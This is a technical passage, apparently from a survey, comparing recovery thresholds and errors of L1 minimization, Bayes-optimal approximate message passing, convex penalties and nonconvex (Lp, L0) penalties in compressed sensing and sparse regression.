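An exhaustive search can recover the signal from $k+1$ measurements. Let $S$ be the true support and $T$ any other set of $k$ columns. If every $M$ columns of $F$ are linearly independent, as they are with probability one for a Gaussian matrix, then the span of $T$ does not contain the span of $S$. The data lie in the span of $S$, so $T$ can fit them only if they fall in the intersection of the two spans, which has a lower dimension. For coefficients with a continuous distribution, this has probability zero. There are finitely many sets $T$, so with probability one none of them fits, and the limit for exhaustive search is $\alpha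 = \rho$ as $N$ grows.

This argument applies to one randomly drawn signal. To recover every vector with $k$ nonzeros using the same matrix, an exhaustive search needs $M \ge 2k$, because otherwise two different vectors of this kind would have the same measurements.

The potential $U(\tau^2)$ gives the same limit. When $\tau$ is small, the mutual information between a coefficient and its noisy copy grows like $\rho\log(1/\tau)$, because only nonzero coefficients take more digits to specify as $\tau$ shrinks. Without noise, the potential near $\tau = 0$ therefore behaves like $(\alpha-\rho)\log\tau$ plus a constant. If $\alpha > \rho$, it falls to minus infinity as $\tau \to 0$, so exact recovery is always the deepest minimum.

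Wu and Verdú proved the limit for general signal distributions, replacing the density with Rényi's information dimension, which measures how fast the number of bits needed to describe a coefficient grows with the required precision. The information dimension equals $\rho$ when the nonzeros have a continuous distribution, but it is zero when they are all $\pm1$. In that case there are only finitely many possible signals, and a single noiseless measurement with generic real weights distinguishes them all. The limit $\alpha = \rho$ therefore depends on the nonzeros being continuous, as they are in the Bernoulli-Gaussian prior.

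### The Bayes-AMP line

Replacing soft thresholding with the posterior mean gives the condition for Bayes-AMP:

$$\alpha_{BP}(\rho) = \max_{\tau}\frac{\mathrm{mmse}(\tau^2)}{\tau^2}.$$

Zero error is the only fixed point of state evolution above this line. Below it, there is also a fixed point at a positive error, where the iteration stops before the error reaches zero. With the correct prior, this line never lies above the L1 line.

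The two denoisers differ in how $R$ changes as the noise falls. The table lists $R$ for $\rho = 0.1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$.

| Noise level $\tau$ | $R$, posterior mean | $R$, soft thresholding at $1.14\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.180 | 0.216 |
| 0.3 | 0.207 | 0.255 |
| 0.1 | 0.172 | 0.303 |
| Limit at zero | 0.100 | 0.329 |

The posterior mean's ratio peaks at 0.208 near $\tau = 0.28$, an intermediate noise level where many nonzero coefficients are about as large as the noise peaks on the zeros. At lower noise, almost all the nonzeros are easy to distinguish from the noise, each contributes an error of only about $\tau^2$, and the ratio falls to $\rho$. Soft thresholding's ratio keeps rising as the noise falls, because it still shrinks the coefficients it has identified.

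At $\rho = 0.1$, Bayes-AMP needs $\alpha$ above 0.208 and L1 needs $\alpha$ above 0.329. The next table compares the boundaries at other densities. The Bayes-AMP column is for Gaussian nonzeros, and the last column is for non-negative signals.

| Density ρ | Counting limit | Bayes-AMP | L1 | L1, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.052 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.208 | 0.329 | 0.265 |
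| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.355 | 0.511 | 0.410 |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.615 |

In their analysis of dictionary learning, Sakata and Kabashima report a critical density of 0.317 for $\alpha = 0.5$. They note that it generally agrees with the density at which Bayes-AMP with a known dictionary acquires extra fixed points, and the maximum formula above gives the same value. L1 would need $\alpha = 0.665$, or a third more measurements, to recover a signal of that density.

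At $\alpha = 0.5$, using L1 instead of an efficient algorithm with the correct prior loses the range from 0.193 to 0.317. The hard phase lies between 0.317 and 0.5. Judging by the performance of AMP, this second loss is not caused by using a convex penalty.

### Why one transition is continuous and the other a jump

If $\alpha$ is slightly below the L1 line, soft thresholding stops improving only at a very low noise level $\tau$, because $R$ reaches $\alpha$ only near $\tau = 0$. In the example with $\kappa = 1.14$ and $\alpha = 0.303$, the iteration stops at $\tau = 0.1$, with a mean squared error of 3% of the signal's mean square. At $\alpha = 0.255$, it stops at $\tau = 0.3$, with an error of 23%. The error shrinks continuously to zero as $\alpha$ rises to the line. This continuous decrease occurs for any distribution of the nonzeros because $R$ for soft thresholding always increases as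 the noise falls, as Donoho and colleagues proved.

The peak near $\tau = 0.28$ determines where Bayes-AMP fails. When $\alpha$ is slightly above the Bayes-AMP line, the iteration slows down near this noise level before the error converges to zero. When $\alpha$ falls below 0.208, the iteration stops there instead, and the final error jumps from 0 to 17% of the signal's mean square. The slowdown also explains why Krzakala and colleagues found that the number of iterations diverges as $\alpha$ approaches the line from above.

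Physicists call a jump of this kind a first-order transition and a continuous change a second-order transition. Zdeborová and Krzakala link the hardness of inference problems to first-order transitions, where an algorithm can stay trapped in a state that is no longer the best. L1 minimization avoids this problem because an algorithm can always find the minimizer.

### Very sparse signals and the sizes of the nonzeros

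As ρ goes to zero, the optimal L1 threshold grows like $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\rho)}$ in units of the noise. It has to be this high to suppress noise on the zeros, which vastly outnumber the nonzeros. The squared bias on each nonzero coefficient then dominates everything else, and

$$\alpha_{L1}(\rho) \approx 2\rho\ln(1/\rho).$$

The number of measurements per nonzero coefficient therefore grows slowly but without bound as $\rho$ decreases. It is 2.6 at $\rho = 0.2$, 3.3 at $\rho = 0.1$ and 6.1 at $\rho = 0.01$. The approximation is crude at these densities and gives 9.2 at $\rho = 0.01$.

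Bayes-AMP does not escape the logarithm, but it can reduce the factor in front. When ρ is small, the posterior mean detects a coefficient once it exceeds about $\tau\sqrt{2\ln(1/\rho)}$. A coefficient below that level contributes its full square to the error, and one above it contributes only about $\tau^2$. Writing $u$ for the detection level and $V$ for the size of a random nonzero coefficient, the condition for recovery becomes, to leading order,

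$$\alpha_{BP}(\rho) \approx 2\rho\ln(1/\rho)\;\max_u \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[V^2\,;\,V<u\big]}{u^2},$$

where the expectation counts only coefficients smaller than $u$. For Gaussian nonzeros the maximum is 0.214, so in this limit Bayes-AMP needs less than a quarter as many measurements as L1. The convergence is again slow, and at $\rho = 0.01$ it still needs half as many.

If all the nonzeros have the same size, the maximum is one, and the leading term is the same as for L1. The coefficients then all become detectable at the same noise level, which the algorithm must reach before finding any of them. When the sizes vary, Bayes-AMP finds the largest coefficients first. This lowers the effective noise, which makes smaller coefficients detectable, and so on. L1 also finds the large ones first, but it biases each coefficient it has found by the same amount, and that bias alone is enough to determine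 its line.

The Bayes-AMP line depends strongly on the distribution of the nonzeros. At $\rho = 0.1$, the line is at 0.208 for Gaussian nonzeros, and the minimax error that Donoho and colleagues computed implies that it is at most 0.3025 for any distribution. For the least favourable distribution, knowing the prior reduces the number of measurements needed by only 8% compared with L1.

At high density, the Bayes-AMP line can reach the counting limit $\alpha = \rho$. Krzakala and colleagues computed the line for Gaussian nonzeros with mean zero, Gaussian nonzeros with mean one, and an equal mixture of two narrow Gaussians centred at −1 and 1. For the mixture, Bayes-AMP succeeds down to the counting limit when ρ is above about 0.8. The ratio $R$ then has no intermediate peak higher than its limit at zero, and the hard phase disappears.

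### Reaching the counting limit with spatial coupling

The hard phase also depends on the measurement matrix. If one can choose the matrix, a seeding matrix lets Bayes-AMP recover signals from far fewer measurements than it needs with a homogeneous matrix. The entries of a seeding matrix are still independent with mean zero, but their variance differs from block to block.

The construction divides the signal into $L$ equal blocks. The first block, the seed, receives measurements at a rate $\alpha_{\text{seed}}$ above the Bayes-AMP line, while the others receive them at a rate $\alpha_{\text{bulk}}$ only slightly above ρ. The overall measurement ratio is

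$$\alpha = \frac{\alpha_{\text{seed}} + (L-1)\,\alpha_{\text{bulk}}}{L},$$

so with many blocks the cost of the seed becomes negligible. In the spatially coupled version, each group of measurements mixes only neighbouring blocks. Bayes-AMP first recovers the seed. The seed's errors then stop contributing noise to the measurements that it shares with the second block, which lowers that block's effective noise enough to get past the peak in $R$. The second block helps the third in the same way, and recovery travels through the signal as a wave.

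Krzakala and colleagues compare this with the growth of a crystal in a supercooled liquid. The wave advances because exact recovery is the deeper minimum of the potential for every $\alpha > \rho$. Seeding doesn't help L1 because L1 has no second, deeper minimum. With 20 blocks and an overall $\alpha$ of 0.426, seeded Bayes-AMP recovers Gaussian signals of density 0.4. At the same $\alpha$, L1 reaches a density of 0.150 with a homogeneous matrix and 0.145 with the best seeding matrix they found. At $\alpha = 0.130$, the densities are 0.1 for seeded Bayes-AMP, 0.016 for L1 with a homogeneous matrix, and 0.014 for L1 with the best seeding matrix.

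Their argument relied on methods from physics. Donoho, Javanmard and Montanari then proved that AMP with spatially coupled matrices reaches the limit when the prior is correct. They stated the result in terms of the information dimension, so it also covers signals that are not strictly sparse.

For banded matrices, the wave moves at a constant speed, so the number of iterations grows in proportion to the number of blocks. For a triangular design, in which each block also interacts with distant ones, it grows only logarithmically with the number of blocks. In both cases, the number of iterations diverges as $\alpha$ approaches the limit ρ.

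Seeding requires control over the matrix. An engineer designing a scanner may have that control, but a statistician whose predictors come with the data does not, nor does someone seeking the sparse code of an activation in a given dictionary. In the last two cases, the line for the existing matrix still applies.

### Simulations and other matrices

Krzakala and colleagues simulated signals with 15,000 entries and density 0.4, using two measurement ratios on each side of the Bayes-AMP line. The error levelled off at a positive value for ratios below the line and went to zero for ratios above it. Gaussian matrices and matrices of random signs gave the same results, apart from small finite-size effects.

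They also tested seeding matrices on signals with 40,000 entries, at density 0.4 and $\alpha = 0.5$, where a homogeneous matrix fails. One design had 15 blocks and entries of 0, 1 or −1 before scaling, and the other had 10 blocks and Gaussian entries. Bayes-AMP recovered the signal with both, and the error in each block followed the predicted curve.

The type of entry makes no difference because the derivation of state evolution uses only the entries' mean and variance. Donoho and colleagues cite a proof that extends state evolution to independent non-Gaussian entries. The mean does matter, but one can remove it by subtracting the average measurement from every measurement and each column's average from that column.

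Storing the matrix, which has 800 million entries at $N = 40{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, was the main limit on the size of these simulations. Barbier (2015), in *Statistical Physics and Approximate Message Passing Algorithms for Sparse Linear Estimation Problems*, therefore studied structured operators, which take much less memory and computation than fully random matrices. Combined with spatial coupling, these operators brought the algorithm close to optimal performance, which suggests that the matrix entries do not need to be fully independent.

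Some structure in the matrix does matter, however. Seeding matrices have independent entries, but changing the pattern of variances alone moves the Bayes-AMP line a long way. Correlated columns can move all the lines, including the counting limit. In the extreme case of two identical columns, the data don't determine which of the two coefficients is nonzero, however large $\alpha$ is.

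## What any convex penalty loses when there is noise

When the measurements are noisy, no method recovers the signal exactly, so we compare methods by the size of their errors relative to the noise. The LASSO has larger errors than Bayes-AMP here too, and a theorem shows that most of this loss comes from requiring the penalty to be convex. A convex penalty designed for the true prior cannot beat Bayes-AMP and usually does worse.

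### The noise sensitivity of the LASSO

Donoho and colleagues define noise sensitivity as the ratio of the mean squared error to the noise variance, for the worst signal of a given density and the best λ for that signal. Their formula follows from state evolution. In the worst case the nonzero coefficients are very large, and soft thresholding has error $\alpha_{L1}(\rho)\,\tau^2$. Substituting this for $E$ in $\tau^2 = (\Delta + E)/\alpha$ and solving gives

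$$E = \frac{\alpha_{L1}(\rho)}{\alpha - \alpha_{L1}(\rho)}\;\Delta.$$

At ρ = 0.1, where the L1 line is at α = 0.329, the worst-case error is 0.49Δ at α = 1, 1.9Δ at α = 0.5 and more than 15Δ at α = 0.35. Below the line, no choice of λ gives a finite bound. The error then grows with the square of the nonzero coefficients, so making them ten times larger can make the error a hundred times larger with the same noise.

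At ρ = 0.1, nonzeros of moderate size, $3.1\tau$, already produce 98% of the worst-case scalar error. L1 works in the same region with noise as without it. Earlier guarantees based on the restricted isometry constant covered only a relatively small part of this region.

For a Bernoulli-Gaussian signal, the LASSO's error approaches the worst-case formula as the noise vanishes, because almost all the nonzeros become large compared with the noise. Bayes-AMP's scalar error approaches $\rho\tau^2$ instead, and the same substitution gives $E = \rho\Delta/(\alpha-\rho)$, which is the error of least squares when the support is known. At ρ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, both methods recover the signal exactly without noise, but with a little noise the LASSO's error is 1.9Δ, nearly eight times Bayes-AMP's 0.25Δ.

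### A lower bound for every convex penalty

The LASSO uses only the sparsity of the signal, so a convex penalty tailored to the prior might seem able to close the gap. Celentano and Montanari (2019), in *Fundamental Barriers to High-Dimensional Regression with Convex Penalties*, proved that in general it cannot. They study estimators of the form

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x\; \tfrac12\|y-Fx\|^2 + J(x),$$

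where $J$ is convex and symmetric, meaning that its value does not change when one reorders the coefficients. The statistician may choose $J$ with full knowledge of the prior, and $J$ need not be a sum over coefficients. For a large Gaussian $F$ and almost all values of α and Δ, the error is at least that of Bayes-AMP.

For α > 1 the theorem covers every symmetric convex penalty. For α ≤ 1 it also needs a technical condition called bounded width. The L1 penalty meets this condition, as do strongly convex penalties and SLOPE, a variant of L1 that gives larger coefficients larger weights. Celentano and Montanari expect the result to hold without the condition.

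The argument begins by reducing the problem to denoising. A convex fit corresponds to a fixed point of AMP whose denoiser is the proximal map of a multiple of $J$, and its error is $E = \alpha\tau^2 - \Delta$. Let $R_{\text{cvx}}(\tau)$ be the smallest mean squared error that any proximal map of this kind achieves at noise level τ. Every convex fit then satisfies

$$\alpha - \frac{\Delta}{\tau^2} \;\ge\; \frac{R_{\text{cvx}}(\tau)}{\tau^2}.$$

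The left-hand side increases with τ, while convexity keeps the right-hand side from increasing. When the noise and the penalty are both multiplied by some $t > 1$, the noisy input for a single coefficient $x$ is $x + tu$ and the estimate is $x + tg$, where $u - g = J'(x+tg)$. If $g$ is positive, increasing $t$ cannot lower the slope $J'(x+tg)$, because $J$ is convex, so $g$ cannot grow. The same reasoning applies to the magnitude of a negative $g$, and a similar argument works for vectors. The error $tg$ therefore grows at most in proportion to the noise, so the inequality can hold only at or above one critical noise level, $\tau_{\text{cvx}}$.

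The last step uses the posterior mean, whose scalar error $\mathrm{mmse}(\tau^2)$ is never larger than $R_{\text{cvx}}(\tau)$. At the fixed point of Bayes-AMP, $\alpha\tau^2 - \Delta = \mathrm{mmse}(\tau^2)$, so the fixed point cannot lie above $\tau_{\text{cvx}}$. Since $E$ increases with $\tau$, no convex fit has a smaller error than Bayes-AMP.

The ratio $R_{\text{cvx}}(\tau)/\tau^2$ has no peak at an intermediate noise level, unlike the corresponding ratio for the posterior mean. Convex estimators therefore do not get stuck at a bad fixed point, but they also cannot reach the better one that exists in the hard phase.

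### When the bound is an equality

A convex penalty can match Bayes-AMP if the posterior-mean denoiser at Bayes-AMP's fixed point is the proximal map of a convex function, which requires its slope to be at most one. By Tweedie's formula, the slope meets this bound exactly when the density of the noisy coefficient, which is the prior blurred by Gaussian noise of variance τ², is log-concave. Celentano and Montanari proved that, with noisy measurements, the best convex penalties match Bayes-AMP if and only if this blurred prior is log-concave when τ² takes its value at Bayes-AMP's fixed point.

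Without noise, log-concavity is sufficient but not necessary. For example, L1 and Bayes-AMP both recover a Bernoulli-Gaussian signal exactly above the L1 line, although the signal's prior is not log-concave.

If the prior is log-concave, as Gaussian and Laplace densities are, there is no gap at any α. For a Laplace signal, some convex penalties can therefore get arbitrarily close to the Bayes-optimal error, but the L1 penalty does not yield the posterior mean. For every prior that is not log-concave, a gap opens at some finite α and remains for all larger values. This happens because more measurements lower Bayes-AMP's final noise level, so the noise blurs the prior less, and less blurring can destroy log-concavity but never restore it.

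Convex penalties fall behind the Bayes-optimal estimator as the number of measurements grows. With few measurements, noise hides the shape of the prior, and a convex penalty can use all the information that remains. With more measurements, a good estimator can start to separate zeros from nonzeros, but this requires a denoiser with a slope above one, which no convex penalty can produce.

In the running example of Gaussian nonzeros with ρ = 0.1 and σ² = 1, the blurred prior is log-concave only above the noise level of about 1.06 given earlier. Convex penalties therefore match Bayes-AMP only above that level, where the posterior mean's error is at least 88% of the signal's mean square and Bayes-AMP is little better than estimating zero everywhere.

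### How close L1 is to the best convex penalty

To compute the best penalty, Celentano and Montanari consider only penalties that are sums over coefficients, and conjecture that this restriction does not increase the smallest achievable error. They then search over nondecreasing denoisers with slope at most one. A numerical optimizer can find the one with the smallest mean squared error.

For the running example at τ = 0.3, the best denoiser that a convex penalty can produce follows the posterior mean for inputs up to about 0.44, subtracts 0.41 from inputs between about 0.44 and 4.9, and follows the posterior mean again above that. Its error is 0.0220, which is less than 1% better than the best soft threshold. The posterior mean's error is 0.0187. Much of the posterior mean's advantage comes from information about the sizes of the nonzeros, which a convex penalty can hardly use here.

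At very low noise, soft thresholding is the best of these denoisers for Gaussian nonzeros. If a denoiser subtracts $b$ from large positive inputs, it must return at least $r - b$ for every smaller input $r$, because its slope is at most one. Soft thresholding returns exactly $r - b$ when that is positive and zero for other positive inputs, so it lets through as little noise as possible for a given bias. So no other convex penalty of this type can lower the L1 line for such signals.

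A convex penalty can gain more when the nonzeros take only a few known values. Celentano and Montanari tested two signals of this kind.

### Two experiments

The first experiment had no noise, with N = 2000 and M = 740, so α = 0.37. In the signal, 70% of the coefficients were 0, 15% were 0.2 and 15% were 1. The convex method used these values and their frequencies to search for an exact fit within the convex hull of all reorderings of the signal's entries. This hull is the smallest convex set that contains every candidate signal, so searching it is the tightest convex relaxation of the problem.

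| Result over 500 trials | Convex relaxation | Bayes-AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Signals recovered exactly | 0 | 495 |
| Median relative error | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Smallest relative error | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Largest relative error | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The relative error is the squared error divided by the squared error from guessing the average value for every coefficient. The theory's lower bound on this error for any convex penalty is 0.18 in the large-N limit, close to the observed median. Both methods were given the distribution of the signal, so missing information cannot explain the difference. Non-negative L1 minimization, which is not given the values, would need α above 0.5 at this density.

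The second experiment added noise. The coefficients were −1, 0 or 1 with density 0.2, and again N = 2000. For each noise level and measurement ratio, Celentano and Montanari computed a convex penalty optimized for this prior and compared it with Bayes-AMP and the theoretical Bayes error:

- At α = 0.45, the convex penalty matched Bayes-AMP, but both were far from the Bayes error.
- At α = 0.5 and 0.6, the convex penalty did worse than Bayes-AMP, which in turn did worse than the Bayes-optimal estimator.
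- At α = 0.75, Bayes-AMP attained the Bayes error at every noise level, and the convex penalty did not.

The convex estimator's simulated errors nearly matched the lower bound. At α = 0.45, a better convex penalty would not have helped, and the remaining loss was computational. At α = 0.75, there was no computational loss, and the whole gap came from convexity.

### The size of the gap at high and low noise

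When α is large, the other coefficients add little interference, and $\tau^2$ is close to $\Delta/\alpha$. Celentano and Montanari show that the gap between the error of the best convex penalty and the Bayes error is then at least the gap between the errors of the corresponding scalar denoisers at that noise level, up to a correction of order $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. The estimate is informative when Δ grows with α, so that the scalar gap does not vanish. If $\Delta/\alpha$ stays at 0.09 in the running example, the gap for penalties that are sums over coefficients is about 0.0033, or 18% of the Bayes error.

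When the noise is strong, the gap closes quickly. Let $s$ be the signal's mean square divided by Δ. For a signal with mean zero and skewness $S$, the gap as a fraction of the signal's mean square is at most about

$$\tfrac12 S^2(\alpha s)^2$$

as $s$ goes to zero. If the third moment vanishes, as for any symmetric prior, the bound becomes $\tfrac16K^2(\alpha s)^3$, where $K$ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of how much heavier the tails are than a Gaussian's. Both $S$ and $K$ are zero for a Gaussian signal, for which a ridge penalty is optimal. For the Bernoulli-Gaussian prior, $K = 3(1-\rho)/\rho$, which is 27 at ρ = 0.1. Sparser signals therefore need more noise before the bound becomes small.

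When α is large, a nonconvex correction may recover most of the loss. Celentano and Montanari conjecture that taking one posterior-mean step after the convex fit, as described earlier for the LASSO, would nearly match Bayes-AMP, because the convex fit's noise level is already close to the lowest possible. They suspect that this two-step method would also be more robust to model misspecification than Bayes-AMP.

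### Whether any efficient algorithm beats Bayes-AMP

Convex estimators are only one class of efficient algorithms. A broader conjecture, which Celentano and Montanari trace to ideas from statistical physics, is that no polynomial-time algorithm has a smaller asymptotic mean squared error than Bayes-AMP. Their precise version assumes a Gaussian matrix, a known prior and a positive noise level.

The restriction to positive noise matters because, without noise, a signal whose coefficients each take one of a few known rational values can be recovered in polynomial time from even a single measurement. The Lenstra-Lenstra-Lovász algorithm, which finds short vectors in a lattice, does this by finding an exact integer relation between the measurement and the entries of $F$. The method requires an enormous number of digits of precision, and any noise that is not exponentially small destroys the relation.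 In principle it applies to the three-valued signal of the first experiment, so Bayes-AMP's success there is not the limit of what efficient algorithms can do.

The lower bound for convex penalties supports the conjecture, since none of those estimators beats Bayes-AMP. Other evidence concerns local search. Maleki and colleagues describe results for sparse regression in which the vectors that fit well form separate clusters. A search from a random start usually begins in a cluster without the true signal, and it must pass through vectors that fit much worse to leave. But this rules out only methods that move gradually through that landscape, and another cost function might be easier to optimize.

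The most precise recent result is for a different problem, estimating the matrix $\theta\theta^{\top}$ from $\theta\theta^{\top}/\sqrt{N}$ plus Gaussian noise. The vector $\theta$ has $N$ independent entries from a known prior. *Degree-o(n) optimality of Approximate Message Passing* (Fu, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for almost every signal strength, no polynomial in the entries of the data matrix has a smaller asymptotic error than Bayes-AMP if its degree grows more slowly than $N$. Polynomials of degree proportional to $\log N$ can come arbitrarily close to Bayes-AMP's error, and polynomials of degree proportional to $N$ can approach the Bayes error.

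A common heuristic equates polynomials of degree $D$ with algorithms whose running time is roughly exponential in $D$. Under this heuristic, beating Bayes-AMP in this matrix problem would take almost exponential time. The new result goes much further than an earlier lower bound for this problem, cited by Maleki and colleagues, which excluded only polynomials of constant degree. It is still indirect evidence for sparse regression, where the data have a different structure. Fu and colleagues believe their proof method may extend to other models.

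The conjecture for noisy sparse regression remains open, and results for other models are reasons for caution. In tensor PCA, where the data are a noisy array with three or more indices, low-degree polynomials do better than AMP. The heuristic linking degree to running time also fails for some models, in which efficient algorithms succeed even though it predicts they will fail.

### The case for L1

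For very sparse signals, the LASSO is close to the best possible in the worst case. Lecué and Shang (2026), in *Sharp convergence rate of the estimation error of LASSO*, recount that early theory fell slightly short of the minimax rate, which is the best worst-case rate of any estimator. Later work showed that a well-tuned LASSO attains it. In the notation used here, the mean squared error is of order

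$$\Delta\,\frac{\rho}{\alpha}\,\ln\frac{e}{\rho}.$$

The noise-sensitivity formula agrees with this. As ρ goes to zero, $\alpha_{L1}(\rho)$ approaches $2\rho\ln(1/\rho)$, so the worst-case error approaches $2(\rho/\alpha)\ln(1/\rho)\,\Delta$. This is consistent with the lower bound for convex penalties, because the minimax rate assumes that only the signal's sparsity is known, while Bayes-AMP also uses the distribution of the nonzeros.

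For a particular signal, the difference can still be large. At ρ = 0.01 and α = 0.5, with Gaussian nonzeros and very low noise, the LASSO's error is 0.14Δ and Bayes-AMP's is 0.02Δ. Lecué and Shang derive upper and lower bounds that depend on the individual signal and match up to constant factors. The bounds include a squared bias of order λ² for each coefficient above the penalty level. With the usual choice of λ, this bias alone produces the logarithmic factor for signals with large nonzeros. They regard it as a nuisance that a better estimator would avoid, since the penalty is no longer useful once the large coefficients have been identified. When all the nonzeros are small, the LASSO's error can be far below the worst-case rate.

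The usual λ can also be larger than necessary. It is chosen to exceed the largest correlation between the noise and any column of $F$, but Liu points out that this maximum can be much smaller when many columns cluster around a few directions. The standard value then shrinks the coefficients more than the noise requires.

L1 also has practical advantages. The LASSO needs one tuning parameter and no model of the nonzeros, which matters when the prior is unknown or wrong. Even with the correct prior, Bayes-AMP often diverged in Celentano and Montanari's second experiment when they used the noise levels predicted by state evolution, so they had to estimate the noise level from the residual at each step. Its results also varied enough that they reported the median of 50 runs, whereas a single run of the convex estimator at each setting agreed with the theory.

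## Nonconvex penalties between L1 and L0

A nonconvex penalty can stop rising once a coefficient is large, which removes the bias that the L1 penalty causes in large coefficients. Nonconvex penalties still need no model of the nonzero coefficients, only a choice of one or two parameters. They include $|x|^p$ with $p<1$, the count of nonzero coefficients (L0), and two penalties that statisticians designed as compromises between L1 and L0.

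### Denoisers that jump

With $|x|^p$ in place of $|x|$, the scalar problem is

$$\min_x\; \tfrac12(r-x)^2 + \lambda|x|^p.$$

For $0<p<1$, the penalty is infinitely steep at zero, so $x=0$ is always a local minimum. When $r$ is large enough, a second local minimum appears closer to $r$. The denoiser returns the lower of the two, so its output jumps at the input where the two minima have equal values. For $p=\tfrac12$, the output jumps from zero to $\lambda^{2/3}$ at $r = 1.5\,\lambda^{2/3}$. For general $p$, the formulas in *Does ℓp-minimization outperform ℓ1-minimization?* (Zheng, Maleki and colleagues, 2015) imply that the output jumps from zero to $2(1-p)/(2-p)$ times the input. This factor is zero for L1, 0.18 for $p=0.9$ and one for L0.

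The L0 case has a simple formula. Setting a coefficient to zero costs $r^2/2$ in fit, and keeping it costs $\lambda$, whatever its size. The result is hard thresholding:

$$\eta_{\text{hard}}(r) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r| > \sqrt{2\lambda},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

JumpReLU, an activation function used in some sparse autoencoders, is the one-sided version of hard thresholding. For $0<p<1$, the denoiser still shrinks large inputs, but only by about $\lambda p|r|^{p-1}$, which approaches zero as $|r|$ grows.

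Removing the bias helps only when the noise is low. The table compares mean squared errors for the running example of Gaussian nonzeros with $\rho=0.1$ and $\sigma^2=1$, using the best threshold in each case.

| Noise level τ | Posterior mean | Soft thresholding | Hard thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0187 | 0.0220 | 0.0234 |
| 0.1 | 0.0017 | 0.0030 | 0.0019 |

At $\tau=0.3$, hard thresholding needs a high threshold, about 0.84, because every false positive keeps its full noise, so it discards many true nonzeros. At $\tau=0.1$, a threshold of 0.3 is enough, and most nonzeros exceed it.

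### Replica thresholds for L2, L1 and L0

Kabashima, Wadayama and Tanaka (2009), in *A typical reconstruction limit of compressed sensing based on Lp-norm minimization*, asked how many noiseless measurements are needed to recover a sparse signal by minimizing $\sum_i|x_i|^p$ for $p=2$ and $p=1$, or the number of nonzeros for $p=0$. They used the same kind of zero-temperature calculation as Rangan and colleagues, but required an exact fit to the measurements. Under the replica-symmetric assumption, recovery is possible where the zero-error solution is stable.

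For $p=2$ the threshold is $\alpha=1$, so minimizing the sum of squares fails when there are fewer measurements than unknowns. For $p=1$ the calculation gives the L1 line, with a predicted threshold of $\alpha=0.83129$ at $\rho=0.5$. Kabashima and colleagues tested this value by solving a million random problems at each of several sizes between $N=10$ and $N=30$, then extrapolated to infinite $N$ and got 0.83165.

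For L0 the threshold is $\alpha=\rho$, the counting limit. In state evolution, when $\tau$ is very small, a hard threshold can be many noise standard deviations above zero and still below almost all the nonzeros. The zeros then contribute almost no error and each nonzero contributes $\tau^2$. The next value of $\tau^2$ is $\rho\tau^2/\alpha$, so the error shrinks whenever $\alpha>\rho$. Soft thresholding cannot reach this limit because of its bias. Zheng and colleagues proved the same condition for every $p<1$ and every distribution of the nonzeros, provided the algorithm uses the best threshold at each noise level.

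*Statistical Mechanical Analysis of a Typical Reconstruction Limit of Compressed Sensing* (2010) extends the L0 and L1 results to all rotationally invariant random matrices. It notes that the thresholds can change for other matrices, which arise in practice when the signal is sparse in a non-orthogonal basis.

### Why the replica-symmetric solution is unstable

Replica symmetry requires the solution to withstand small perturbations. In the notation used here, it fails when

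$$\mathbb{E}\big[\eta'(r)^2\big] > \alpha.$$

This is the de Almeida-Thouless condition from spin-glass theory, and in AMP it means that small perturbations of the estimate grow. Suppose one adds a small random perturbation of variance $v$ to every coordinate of the current estimate. The linear step turns it into a perturbation of $r$ with variance $v/\alpha$, and the denoiser multiplies each coordinate of that perturbation by its slope $\eta'(r)$. After one iteration the variance is $v\,\mathbb{E}[\eta'(r)^2]/\alpha$, which is larger than $v$ exactly when the condition holds.

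For soft thresholding the slope is zero or one, so the average squared slope is the fraction of nonzero estimates. Above the L1 line this fraction is below $\alpha$, and the solution is stable. If the denoiser has a jump, however, moving all inputs by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ carries a fraction of the coefficients proportional to $\epsilon$ across the threshold, and each of these outputs changes by a fixed amount. The mean squared change is then of order $\epsilon$, far larger than $\epsilon^2$, so the average squared slope is infinite and the replica-symmetric solution is unstable at every $\alpha$ and $\rho$. Kabashima and colleagues drew this conclusion for L0, and Sakata (2016) drew it in *Evaluation of Generalized Degrees of Freedom for Sparse Estimation by Replica Method* for L0-penalized regression on data without a sparse signal. The same reasoning applies to every $p<1$.

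The instability undermines the calculation for the minimizer more than the predictions for AMP. Zheng and colleagues proved that state evolution gives the mean squared error of AMP with these denoisers after any fixed number of steps, if one smooths the jump slightly and then lets the smoothing go to zero. They needed the replica-symmetric assumption only to connect AMP's best fixed point with the global minimizer. For L0, the counting argument confirms the threshold $\alpha=\rho$ without replicas, but it requires an exhaustive search. For $0<p<1$, the claim that the global minimizer recovers the signal down to $\alpha=\rho$ still depends on the replica-symmetric assumption, which fails the stability test.

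### What AMP reaches from a start at zero

The favourable threshold $\alpha=\rho$ applies to an algorithm whose error is already small. For $p<1$, state evolution can have several fixed points, as it does for Bayes-AMP, and an algorithm that starts from $x=0$ stops at the one with the largest error. Zheng and colleagues calculated how many measurements are needed to make zero the only fixed point for the least favourable distribution of the nonzeros. Only values of $p$ above about 0.9 need fewer measurements than L1, and only slightly fewer. Small values of $p$ need many more.

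The sizes of the nonzeros make a large difference here. At $\rho=0.1$, state evolution gives the following requirements for hard thresholding with the best threshold at each step:

| Nonzeros | L1 | Hard thresholding | Bayes-AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.329 | 0.262 | 0.208 |
| All of one size, random signs | 0.329 | 0.45 | at most 0.3025 |

Variation in the sizes of the nonzeros helps hard thresholding for the same reason it helps Bayes-AMP. If all nonzeros have the same size, the threshold has to separate them from the noise all at once. Soft thresholding works better in that case because a lower threshold lets it make partial use of weak evidence. Zheng and colleagues found a similar contrast for the $p=0.75$ penalty, which does much better than L1 on Gaussian nonzeros.

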